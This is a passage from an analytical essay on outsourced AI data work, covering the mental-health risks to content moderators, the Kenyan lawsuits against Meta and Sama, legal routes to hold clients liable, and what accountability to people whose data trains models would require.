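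The study would also need a fair comparison group. Firms already decide who reviews violent videos and who reviews spam, so they could choose at random which moderators get less violent material. Randomly assigning people to watch murders would be unethical, but in this design nobody would see more violence than they otherwise would have. The earlier trial of Sama's jobs shows that an outsourcing firm can cooperate with random assignment.

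If 15% of moderators with the normal load developed PTSD within a year and 5% of those with the reduced load did, the study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 10% and 5%, it would need about 430 in each group. Large outsourcing firms employ enough moderators for a study of either size, so the main obstacle is probably that a clear result could be used against the firms in court.

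### Counselling, screening and blurred images

Companies usually reply that they provide support. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but were no less distressed overall. This comparison may understate the benefit, because people who feel worse are more likely to ask for help. Most moderators (61%) said the service made them feel heard or valued. About 31% had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they were considerably more distressed than the rest. A counsellor paid by the employer will always have some difficulty reassuring people about confidentiality.

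The most favourable evidence comes from TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that runs a resilience programme during paid working hours. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 of its moderators, nearly all in Southeast Asia and India. Their scores for secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, and burnout rose slightly.

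All of the researchers worked for TaskUs, and there was no comparison group. The first measurement came up to three months after people had started, too late to catch any early harm. Only 131 people remained at the last measurement, when they had been in the job for about 14 months on average, and those who became ill may have been among those no longer in the study. Still, such flat scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that moderation injures nearly everyone who does it.

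Savio and colleagues argue that withholding the programme from some moderators to create a control group would have been unethical, but this assumes that the programme worked, which nobody knew. The firm could also have compared two versions of it, as Savio and colleagues suggest for later research, or introduced it in one office at a time. Such trials are possible in related work. *Secondary distress in violence researchers*, for instance, reports a randomised trial of group debriefings for people who study violence.

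TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits that may put them at risk. Screening could prevent some injuries, but it turns away people who may badly need the job. It also conflicts with clients' hiring needs. A company moderating posts about a war in Ethiopia has to hire people who speak the local languages, and many of them will have lost friends or relatives in that war.

Changing what moderators see is more direct. Savio and colleagues cite several studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient. These studies measured immediate reactions, so it isn't known whether blurring prevents PTSD. Blurring also does little for a moderator who must listen to a scream or read a description of abuse. In another experiment, moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and the experienced moderators reported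 more stress afterwards.

Shorter exposure and rotation between types of content are sensible precautions given the link between exposure and distress, but the evidence for them comes mainly from other professions. They would also cost money, since a firm that cut each moderator's exposure to violent material from four hours a day to two would need twice as many people to review it, though they could spend the rest of their shifts on other work. Software can reduce the amount of material that people review. TikTok is replacing some of its human moderators with AI, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). Whether this helps the remaining moderators depends on which posts the software leaves to them, because they could see fewer posts but a larger share of disturbing ones.

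Extra pay for working with graphic material, such as the bonus on OpenAI's contract with Sama, does not prevent psychological injury. Such pay can be fair when workers know the danger, so its fairness depends partly on what moderators understood when they agreed to the work.

### Did moderators agree to the risk?

Several of the African moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed had accepted the job without knowing what it was. Advertisements mentioned customer service or translation. One man from the Nigerian market said he learned what the work involved only on the first day of training. Another moderator recalled that the training videos were not violent. Two of the researchers write in Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet* that firms tend not to tell recruits about the psychological risks. In an article excerpted by Longreads, new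 recruits from an informal settlement in Nairobi described being hired by Sama as a dream come true.

These moderators consented to an office job. Their consent doesn't cover PTSD, because nobody can accept a risk they haven't heard of. The firms were in a better position to know about the risk, since DSM-5 had recognised viewing traumatic material at work as a possible cause of PTSD in 2013, six years before Sama started moderating for Facebook.

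TaskUs says that it explains the role to applicants and has them acknowledge the risk. This is much better, but acknowledging the risk before the first shift has limits, because reading that some videos will be disturbing is very different from seeing hundreds of them. Recruits therefore need a real chance to change their minds. A local graduate can resign after a week, but someone who has moved from Ethiopia to Nairobi, has no valid permit and fears prison at home can hardly do so.

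To warn recruits honestly, a firm would also have to admit how little is known about the risk. It could tell them that most moderators in the better-run workplaces researchers have studied do not develop PTSD, but that some moderators become seriously ill and nobody can reliably predict who will. Many people would still take the job, and stopping them would be patronising.

Even fully informed consent covers only the risk that remains after the employer has taken reasonable precautions. A roofer who agrees to work at a height has not agreed to work without a harness. Similarly, a moderator who knows she will see violence has not agreed to let a supervisor refuse her a five-minute break after she has watched her friends die.

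The risk of injury also weakens the defence that workers gain from the job. In the trial of Sama's jobs, people who were hired gained roughly 10,000 shillings a month, and entry-level staff stayed for about 25 months, for a total gain of about 250,000 shillings. The control group earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month. If a moderator with the same gain became too ill to work afterwards, lost earnings at that rate would cancel it within 19 months, even before the cost of treatment. Most moderators may still gain overall, but their gains don't compensate those who are injured.

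Employers in many dangerous trades have to insure workers against injury regardless of fault, so a miner with damaged lungs can claim even if he knew about the dust. The researcher Milagros Miceli compares moderation to coal mining for a similar reason, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency. Such insurance would suit moderation because it would pay for treatment without requiring moderators to prove which video made them ill. It would have to cover people after they leave, and non-disclosure agreements would need an exception so that moderators could tell a doctor what they had seen.

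## Who answers to data workers when the work is outsourced

A moderator who falls ill in Nairobi has insurance only if a company has paid for it. The firm named on her contract may have run out of money, and the company whose posts she reviewed may deny ever having employed her.

### How a chain of contracts divides responsibility

Meta paid Sama to moderate Facebook content, and Sama's Kenyan subsidiary, Samasource Kenya EPZ, employed the moderators. A contract normally creates duties only between the parties that sign it. The subsidiary therefore owed the moderators wages, leave and a safe workplace, but Meta had no contract with them and could argue that it owed them nothing.

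A client can control the working conditions of data workers it does not employ. It typically writes the rules on what to delete, supplies the software, and sets targets for volume and accuracy. A supervisor who refuses someone a five-minute break works for the outsourcing firm, but if the client's terms make the firm lose money whenever a backlog builds up, they also make breaks expensive. Both companies can then deny responsibility, the client because it never refused anyone a break and the firm because it had targets to meet.

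Companies also outsource for reasons other than avoiding liability. A business that needs moderators in dozens of languages may not want to run an office in every region, and a bank may hire a caterer rather than run its own canteen. The law therefore needs some way to distinguish buying a service from running a workforce through another company.

### Legal ideas that can reach the client

One way to decide who is responsible to outsourced data workers is to ask who employs them. Under the control test, a court looks at who decides how, when and where people work. Courts usually also consider who supplies the tools and whether the work is central to the client's business. How the work is done in practice matters more than what the contract calls each party. A court may find that the client is the employer, or that the client and the outsourcing firm employ the workers jointly.

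In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board ruled in January 2024 that Google was a joint employer of YouTube Music staff hired by the outsourcing firm Cognizant and had to bargain with their union. Cognizant's contract ended the next month, and the staff lost their jobs before any bargaining took place. The control test can also discourage clients from improving working conditions, because a client that inspects its contractor's offices and insists on longer breaks looks more like an employer than one that does neither.

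Joint liability makes two companies responsible for the same debt or injury, which avoids the argument about who the employer is. If they are "jointly and severally" liable, the worker can collect the whole sum from either one and leave them to divide the cost. Germany, for instance, makes companies that hire contractors liable for the minimum wage of the contractors' staff.

Due diligence is a firm's duty to find, prevent and remedy abuses in its own operations and those of its suppliers. A client breaks this duty if it fails to look for problems or to act on those it finds, even when another company employs the workers. A content moderator bringing a claim would have to show that the client knew or should have known that the job makes some people ill, and that reasonable steps would have prevented her illness. A client that had taken reasonable steps would win even if the moderator was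 badly hurt.

### Sama before the lawsuits

Samasource's founder, Leila Janah, promoted what she called "microwork", small digital tasks that poor people could be paid to do for companies abroad. According to Vota, the Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about $1.6 million for its work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015, and in 2013 it pledged nearly $100 million to a wider programme of digital jobs in Africa. Samasource said in 2017 that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. Clients of such firms told researchers that the social benefit was "the cherry on top", so they presumably chose suppliers mainly on price and quality.

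Meta first hired Samasource in 2017, to label data, and about 1,500 staff worked on the contract. Moderation for Facebook followed.

In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator in the Nairobi office, led an attempt to form a union, and Sama dismissed him. In the dismissal letter, Sama wrote that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk, but it says that it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows that Meta asked for anything. But the letter suggests that Sama considered its client's reaction when it decided what to do about a union organiser, and a large client can affect how a contractor treats its staff in this way without giving any instructions.

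### The Kenyan suits against Meta and Sama

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. His main claims, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, are that misleading job advertisements, which gave no warning of what the work involved, amounted to forced labour, and that bringing disadvantaged people to Nairobi under false pretences amounted to human trafficking. He also alleges violations of constitutional rights, including dignity, fair pay and freedom of association. He asked the court for 16 remedies, including a declaration that the companies had "jointly and severally" violated the moderators' rights (Kenya Law, 2023).

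In international law, trafficking can mean recruiting someone by deception in order to exploit them, even if they work in a salaried office job and are not locked up. To win on this point, Motaung would have to prove both that the advertisements were misleading and that the job was exploitative.

Meta replied that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company. On 6 February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case, saying it would be premature, according to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023).

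By then Sama had announced that it was leaving content moderation, and Meta was moving the work to another contractor, Majorel. In March 2023 another 43 moderators sued, arguing that Meta was responsible for their working conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba 2026, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*). The group later grew to about 185. They say that Sama dismissed them for organising a union, and that they could not get the same jobs at Majorel because Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre). Proof of such an instruction would be strong evidence of Meta's control, because employers normally decide whom to hire.

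The labour court suspended the dismissals that month and ruled in April that it could hear the case. In an interim ruling in June, it treated Meta as the moderators' principal employer and Sama as Meta's agent, partly because Meta provided the digital workspace. The court was applying the control test, but an interim finding can change at trial.

In August the court sent the parties to mediation. The moderators had not been paid for four months, according to Foxglove's *Back to court* (2023). The talks collapsed in October, and the moderators' side blamed the companies. One participant quoted by Conflict of Laws said the companies kept asking for more time and then refused to accept responsibility. Foxglove supports the moderators, so these accounts give only one side of the talks. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

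Meta had also appealed against the February and April rulings. The Court of Appeal decided both appeals on 20 September 2024 in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024). Meta had argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply outside the country and so cannot bind foreign firms, according to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The three judges rejected both appeals and found that the labour court had been right to step in when the moderators were about to lose their jobs.

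The ruling means that Meta can be sued in Kenya, but more than four years after Motaung sued, the courts still have not decided whether Meta employed the moderators or owes them anything. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, told Nation that if the moderators win, technology companies as well as their contractors could be liable for wrongdoing inside a contractor's offices.

Another Kenyan case shows that a contractor's office can expose a client to claims from people who never worked there. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute are suing Meta for allegedly promoting hateful posts during the war in Tigray. Gunmen murdered the father of one of the Ethiopians, a chemistry professor, after he was attacked in posts. The High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the case began (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).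 The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 over a dispute about new evidence. Meta has since moved its African moderation to Ghana, so people with similar complaints about later posts may find it harder to sue in Kenya.

### Why Meta ended the contract in 2026

After Sama gave up content moderation, it kept labelling data for Meta, including footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In late February 2026, two Swedish newspapers and the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that annotators in Nairobi were watching footage of the wearers' private lives, including bathroom visits, sex and bank card details (Hapa Kenya (2026)). According to the AI Incident Database, some of the people filmed did not know they were being filmed, and faces sometimes stayed visible despite filtering.

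Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people, most of whom worked on the cancelled programme, according to Capital FM.

When Meta cut ties with Sama, it said only that Sama did not meet its standards. A Kenyan workers' organisation says the real reason was that workers had spoken out, and WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* reports that Meta has not directly addressed this claim. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* argues that Meta cut ties to avoid accountability for labour practices that courts were examining.

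Given the timing, the glasses scandal is by far the most likely trigger. Meta kept buying labelling from Sama through almost four years of lawsuits, but the redundancies came within seven weeks of the newspaper reports. Meta's objection is less clear. It may have found fault with how Sama handled the footage, although Meta itself decided to send private videos to human reviewers. It may also have objected to annotators describing customers' videos to journalists, which would probably break a confidentiality clause even if the public needed to know. Meta has not published enough to show whether either or both were true.

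A company that dismissed its own employees for talking to the press might have to defend itself in a labour court. It usually doesn't have to if it instead cancels a service contract, and the contractor then lawfully makes its staff redundant because there is no more work. The 1,108 workers may therefore never be able to test the allegation of retaliation in court.

Kenyan law required Sama, as the employer, to pay for the redundancies, and did not require the client to contribute. Employers must give a month's notice or a month's wages, plus at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. At Sama's earlier average pay of $301 a month, a worker with two years' service would get roughly $600, and 1,108 such workers would get about $665,000 in total.

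### Who pays if the employer no longer exists

Another 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Samasource Kenya for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One of them, called MAE in the court papers, accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who disobey. The claim comes to 120 million shillings each, or roughly $930,000 at 129 shillings to the dollar. The 185 earlier claimants are asking for $1.6 billion (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*), or about $8.6 million each.

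At $301 a month, $930,000 is more than 250 years' pay, so lost wages can make up very little of these claims. The rest would have to be compensation for illness and violated rights, and a court could award far less than the moderators ask for.

Time (2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was liquidating and that the company blamed the lawsuits. In a liquidation, a company sells its assets and pays its creditors in an order set by law. Lenders with a claim on particular assets usually come first, and many countries then give priority to some unpaid wages, up to a limit. Damages for injury typically come later, alongside ordinary suppliers' bills. The order also depends on which Sama company is being wound up, since the Kenyan subsidiary employed the moderators but the parent is American.

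In a hypothetical case, if a court awarded each moderator $20,000 and Sama could pay ordinary creditors only ten cents on the dollar, each moderator would receive $2,000 from Sama. Recovering the rest could now depend on whether Meta is also liable.

| Who is liable | Paid by Sama | Paid by Meta | Moderator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama alone | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Each company for half | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
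| Both, jointly and severally | $2,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| Meta alone | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

If only Sama is liable, moderators who win in full would receive a tenth of the award, unless Sama had insurance that covers the claims. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full award from Meta, which could then recover what it could from Sama. Before the liquidation, the question of Meta's liability was mostly about which company should bear the cost, but now it probably determines whether most of the compensation is ever paid.

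The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan organisation led by Mutemi, is also asking for compensation outside the courts. According to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026), it wants investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, because the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work. Regulators could prevent the problem by making clients deposit money for wages and injuries before work starts, much as some countries make mining companies pay in advance for cleaning up a site. Contractors with little money of their own could still compete.

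### French, European and international rules

In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations sent a formal notice to Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres and moderation offices around the world. In 2023 Teleperformance had bought Majorel, the firm that replaced Sama. The notice relies on France's 2017 duty of vigilance law, which requires very large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. If a company ignores a notice for three months, a court can order it to comply. Victims can also claim damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented, but they have to prove the connection.

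A Radio France Internationale report carried by allAfrica (2026) details the complaints. Teleperformance's Kenyan subsidiary needs speakers of many languages in one place, so it hires foreigners, who often have no valid permit. Mutemi says emails show the company telling immigration officials that its recruits had come for training, not work. The workers are afraid to complain because they think the company will use their immigration status against them. Anthony Kimani of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, describes heavy productivity demands, close surveillance, anti-union practices and no psychological support. Teleperformance did not respond to the broadcaster, and no court has examined the emails.

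If mediation does not begin by mid-December 2026, when the three months run out, the organisations can sue in France. The report calls this the first time that anyone in Europe has challenged a data company over its subsidiary, but unions had already used the same law against Teleperformance in a 2019 notice about call centres in Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. In 2022 the company signed a worldwide agreement with UNI Global Union that covers the right to organise. If Kimani is right about Kenya, the agreement was not enough to protect that right there.

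Under this law, a French court could hold Teleperformance responsible for its own subsidiary, which would solve half the problem in the Sama case. The court could not use the law against Meta or TikTok for buying the service unless they met its size and location requirements themselves.

The European Union's due diligence directive would reach more clients, but the EU has cut it back heavily. When it took effect in 2024, it was meant to cover EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In 2025 the EU postponed the first deadlines, and in February 2026 it raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion and delayed compliance until July 2029. Foreign companies are covered if their turnover inside the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, as Meta's easily does.

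The 2026 changes also removed the common European rule on when victims can sue for damages. Regulators will still be able to fine companies, but whether a Kenyan moderator can claim compensation will depend on each country's own law. The directive may still lead large clients to inspect their contractors, but it does not help people who became ill at Sama between 2019 and 2023.

In June 2025, member states of the International Labour Organization (ILO) agreed to prepare a binding convention on platform work, with an accompanying recommendation, and scheduled the final vote for June 2026. The draft covers people who work through platforms, whether or not they count as employees, and addresses issues including pay, safety and suspended accounts. It would do much more for the Egyptian microtask workers, who have no formal employer, than for moderators who are already employed by an outsourcing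 firm.

An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so a text adopted in June 2026 could not be in force before mid-2027. Even then, workers in a ratifying country would need national laws and inspectors to enforce it.

| Route | Whom it can reach | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan constitutional suits | Contractor and client | Courts can hear them, but Meta's liability is undecided |
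| French duty of vigilance law | Very large companies based in France | Notice period for Teleperformance nearly over |
| EU due diligence directive | The largest European companies and foreign ones with large EU sales | Applies from July 2029 |
| ILO convention on platform work | Platforms, through national law | Not in force |

### Kenya's plan to protect clients

Kenya's government has been trying to make suits like Motaung's harder to bring. TechCabal described a bill in November 2024 as proposing to hold outsourcing firms liable for employees' claims, while Nation described it as shielding technology companies from lawsuits. Both descriptions fit, because making the outsourcing firm responsible for every claim would free its client from liability.

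President William Ruto was open about why he wanted the law changed. The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* reports that he told a meeting in Nairobi that Sama had asked for his help after the moderators sued, and that the company had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble". He then announced that the law had changed, "so nobody will take you to court again on any matter". This was premature, because the workers still described the changes as proposals in later court papers.

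Nderi (2025) reports that tech workers went to the High Court in 2025 and argued that the Senate had passed the bill unconstitutionally, after intense lobbying by technology companies and their contractors. Even if the bill becomes law, it may not achieve what Ruto promised, because Motaung's claims are based on the constitution, and Kenyan courts can strike down a statute that conflicts with it.

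The Kenyan government has its own reasons to keep technology companies happy. Gathimba thinks it has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. In *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) counted at least 12 publicly documented dealings between the state and global technology companies since 2023, in fields including agriculture and public infrastructure, and found that the agreements behind many of them remain secret. This doesn't prove that anyone paid for the bill, because a minister facing high youth unemployment could sincerely believe that protecting clients is good policy.

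The bill closely matches the critics' fourth premise, that the firms that profit avoid liability. After what happened to Sama, it is also a mistake on its own terms. With the client protected and the contractor in liquidation, injured workers would have nobody to collect from, and their families and public hospitals would have to pay for their treatment.

### What workers have gained outside the courts

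More than 150 moderators who worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi in May 2023 and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, with help from Kenya's communications workers' union. The new union's clearest results so far are publicity and its contribution to Pidoux and colleagues' map of outsourcing firms. Many of these firms keep their clients' names secret, and the map has practical value because workers can't complain to a client whose name they don't know. Pidoux said contractors can profit from hiring where governments enforce rights less strictly (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre). There seems to be no public record of the moderators' union winning a collective agreement on pay or breaks.

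The Data Labelers Association organises annotators, whose needs differ from those of moderators because they are more likely to work alone at home and to change platforms often. An association can collect complaints from workers who will never meet and warn them about clients that don't pay, but it cannot easily call a strike on a microtask platform, where thousands of other people can take the same tasks within minutes. Its most visible achievement is helping to put pressure on Teleperformance, though that pressure has not yet produced a result.

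Raters in the United States won more for a while. People who check Google's search results for a subsidiary of Appen organised with the Alphabet Workers Union, and in January 2023 their pay rose from about $10 an hour to $14 or more. They won the raise without a formal vote or a contract with Google, mainly by embarrassing Google, which had promised better pay to its other contractors' staff. A year later Google announced that it was ending its contract with Appen, and the raters' gain lasted only as long as that contract. There is no good evidence that Google ended it because of the campaign.

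Speaking to journalists had the quickest effect. Within weeks of the reports on Meta's glasses, there was a British data protection inquiry, a privacy investigation in Kenya and a class action in the United States, according to WeeTracker. These actions mainly protect the people in the videos, while the annotators who exposed the problem lost their jobs.

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, tries to show clients which companies treat their workers well. It scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each area has one point for a basic standard and another for a more demanding one, and Fairwork awards a point only if it finds enough evidence. For example, to earn the first point for pay, a company has to show that its workers receive a minimum wage, not just that it promises one.

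Fairwork gave Sama five out of ten in 2023. That is a mediocre score for a firm that advertised living wages, medical cover and mental health support, as TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* notes. Very different workplaces can get the same score, because a firm could earn a five with decent pay and no union, or with a union and poor pay. Fairwork cannot order firms to improve, so its influence depends on whether clients care about the score. Meta kept buying from Sama for more than two years after the rating, and there is no evidence that the score affected its decision to stay or to leave. Scores would matter more if public bodies and large companies refused to buy from firms below a certain mark.

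### Did the lawsuits drive the jobs away?

Sama blamed lawsuits for its liquidation, and Ruto says the lawsuits nearly made the company move to Uganda. If they are right, the moderators' cases led to other Kenyans losing their jobs. This objection to the lawsuits deserves more weight here than in most debates about regulation, because a client can move annotation to another country much faster than a clothing brand can move a factory.

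Moderation offers the best support for the objection. Motaung sued in May 2022, Sama announced in January 2023 that it was leaving the business, cutting about 200 jobs, and Meta's moderation eventually went to Ghana. The lawsuits probably contributed to Sama's exit, although Sama had other reasons to give up work that was damaging its reputation as a social enterprise. The jobs at first stayed in Nairobi, where Majorel took them over, but the moderators who sued say that Majorel refused to hire them.

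The much larger loss of 1,108 jobs in 2026 is weak evidence that lawsuits drive work away. Those workers labelled data, and Meta had kept that work in Nairobi through four years of litigation. Sama then lost Meta, its biggest client, because of the glasses scandal, and went into liquidation seven months later. Legal costs surely weakened Sama, and the possibility of enormous damages would frighten any lender. But a firm that loses its biggest client can fail without being sued. Sama also had a strong interest in blaming the lawsuits, because otherwise it would have had to blame its own dependence on Meta.

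Teleperformance still had a workforce in Kenya in September 2026, despite the court rulings against Meta, so the threat of liability has not driven the whole industry out. The suits may still have led other companies to quietly choose another country, but nobody knows how many.

The size of the risk can be estimated roughly. Suppose every moderator who develops PTSD receives $20,000, and moderators stay for 25 months at 22 nine-hour shifts a month, or 4,950 hours. The cost per hour is then:

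cost per hour = share who become ill × $20,000 ÷ 4,950

| Share who develop PTSD | Cost per hour worked | Rise in a price of $12.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.20 | 1.6% |
| 10% | $0.40 | 3.2% |
| 45% | $1.82 | 14.5% |

The $12.50 is what OpenAI agreed to pay Sama, and the shares cover the range of estimates for different workplaces. A client would hardly notice the cost at the lower rates but might well move the work at the highest. Even then, a government should be willing to lose a job in its present form if it makes nearly half of the staff seriously ill.

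The Kenyan claims, by contrast, seek $8.6 million for each person who becomes ill. Even if only 5% became ill, that would add about $87 an hour, which no client would pay. Companies have good reason to fear a system in which they might owe nothing or a fortune and won't find out for years. Moderators have at least as much reason to dislike it, since they have waited since 2022 without a decision. Fixed compensation, paid through compulsory insurance and backed by the client if the contractor fails, would be better for both. Moderators would give up the chance of a huge award but receive money while they still need treatment.

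Kenya would still take a risk by adopting such a system alone, because Ghana or Uganda could offer cheaper terms. A rule in the client's home market, or in a market as valuable to it as the EU, would apply wherever the client sent the work, so the client would gain much less by moving it. The EU's decision to drop its common liability rule was therefore a loss for data workers in Kenya.

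## What accountability to data subjects would require

People whose voices or photographs helped to train a model usually have no contract with anyone and may never hear of the model, whereas data workers who sue over pay or injury can base their claims on a job. Critics want AI companies to be "accountable" to these data subjects too. Companies also call themselves accountable, so the term needs an exact meaning before anyone can judge whether a law or a licence provides accountability.

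### What the word means

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined career, and they can come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. They don't have to follow every time, but they must be possible, because an actor who risks nothing by giving a bad answer is only supplying information.

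The word "accountability" goes back to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made landholders give him a count of what they owned. Much later, the word came to mean that rulers answer to the people they rule. Data about poor people still mostly flows in the older direction. Whoever holds a phone record or a satellite map can learn a good deal about a village, but the villagers learn little about who holds the data.

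By this definition, a company can be transparent without being accountable, because publishing a description of its training data does not make it answerable to anyone. Consent isn't accountability either, because people give it beforehand and accountability concerns what happens afterwards. A woman who agreed to a recording still needs a way to seek redress if the company breaks its promises. Charity doesn't make a company accountable either. A company that pays for a village clinic may do more good than any court, but it can stop whenever it likes and the village cannot demand a reason.

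Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. Companies that describe themselves as accountable usually mean the virtue, a general willingness to behave well, but data subjects most need the mechanism when a company lacks that willingness.

### Five requirements

Applied to data subjects, the definition leads to four practical requirements, and the complaint about extraction adds a fifth.

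1. People can find out that someone used their data.
2. Someone has standing, meaning the right to bring a complaint, either as a data subject or on behalf of data subjects.
3. A forum can hear the complaint and make the company answer.
4. A remedy exists if the company did wrong.
5. A share of the benefit returns to the people who supplied the data.

The list starts with finding out what a company does because people can't question conduct they don't know about. Unlike the other requirements, the fifth, a share of the benefit, is strictly a standard for the forum to apply. It is on the list because a company could answer fully to a court and still keep to terms that give people nothing. Critics object to what poor people receive as well as to how companies treat them, so a right to complain about worthless terms would not satisfy them.

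### Records of where data came from

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021), written by researchers then at Google, borrows a method from software engineering. It proposes that every dataset come with five documents: a statement of purpose, a design, a diary of how the team carried out the design, a test report and a maintenance plan. For the Swahili maize chatbot, the design would explain why the team recorded farmers in one district and not another. The diary would note that rain on tin roofs made half the March recordings useless.

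Hutchinson and colleagues call such practices necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Their maintenance plan includes a role for a "data contester", who disputes what is in the dataset. A villager could take that role only if she knew the dataset existed and if its maintainers had to reply.

Many datasets lack even basic records. Gordon and Madekufamba, in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, examined 249 African language projects and found that most had no clear copyright or licensing information. If a developer cannot tell who owns a recording, the person who made it has little chance of tracing where it went. The gaps are probably due more to neglect than to secrecy, since careful documentation is often unpaid work that researchers do on top of their other duties.

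Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the content used to train them. A newspaper may recognise its website in such a summary, but the summary will not name individual contributors, such as a farmer who recorded 30 sentences.

### Data protection rights

Data protection law does more to give people standing and a forum. In the EU, and in Kenya under a 2019 act that resembles European law, people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them, object to its use, and demand correction or deletion. They can also complain to a public authority and claim compensation. The Worldcoin ruling showed that a Kenyan court will enforce such rights against a foreign company.

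It is hard for people to find out which companies hold their data. European law generally requires a company that obtained personal data from someone else to inform the people concerned, but makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. A company that copied millions of recordings from the web will probably rely on that exception, leaving people to guess which companies to ask.

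These rights also belong to individuals, but a model can affect a group. Suppose a lender used a few hundred recordings to recognise the accent of a poor district, then charged everyone with that accent more for a loan. Most of the borrowers would have no recording in the dataset to delete. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy rights, and most countries have the same gap. Data protection law also doesn't entitle people to a share of what a company earns from using their data lawfully.

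### Why deleting a recording does not change the model

A company can delete a recording in seconds, but a model that has already learned from it stays exactly as it was. Training changes a model's internal numbers, called weights, in a long series of small steps:

new weights = old weights − step size × correction

Each training step corrects the model's weights, and the correction depends on the examples used in that step and on the weights at that moment. If one woman's recording is used at step 500, it slightly changes the weights. Step 501 starts from those changed weights, and by step 100,000 her recording's influence has mixed with that of everyone else's data.

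If a program stores the average pitch of 1,000 speakers, anyone who knows one speaker's pitch can subtract it and recalculate the average for the other 999. A developer can't subtract step 500 of a model's training in the same way, because all the later steps depended on it.

The sure way to remove a recording's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it, which takes as much computation as the first training. A developer can prepare for deletions by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Removing one person then means retraining one model, about 5% of the work, but the combined system may be less accurate because each model is trained on less data. Quicker methods adjust a finished model until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the recording, but outsiders find it hard to check whether these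 have worked.

Speech models sometimes make it easier to remove the influence of a community's data. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) improved an existing multilingual model's performance in isiXhosa, a South African language, by training an adapter, a small set of weights used for one language. If a community's recordings have affected only the adapter, the company can delete it and keep the rest of the model. This doesn't help if the recordings were also used in the original training.

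Some authorities can order a company to delete the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models developed from users' photos, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. European data protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that they could order the same for a model built on unlawfully processed data. Deleting a model over one speaker among millions would be disproportionate, since her recording hardly affects it. Deletion makes much more sense when a company has taken a whole collection without permission, because deleting only the files would let the company keep what it gained from them.

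### Licences that charge some users

A standard open licence gives a student in Nairobi and a company in California the same permission to use a dataset. The company has far more computers and engineers, so it will usually release a product first. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which Chijioke Okorie, Melissa Omino and their colleagues designed for African datasets, tries to correct this by treating users differently.

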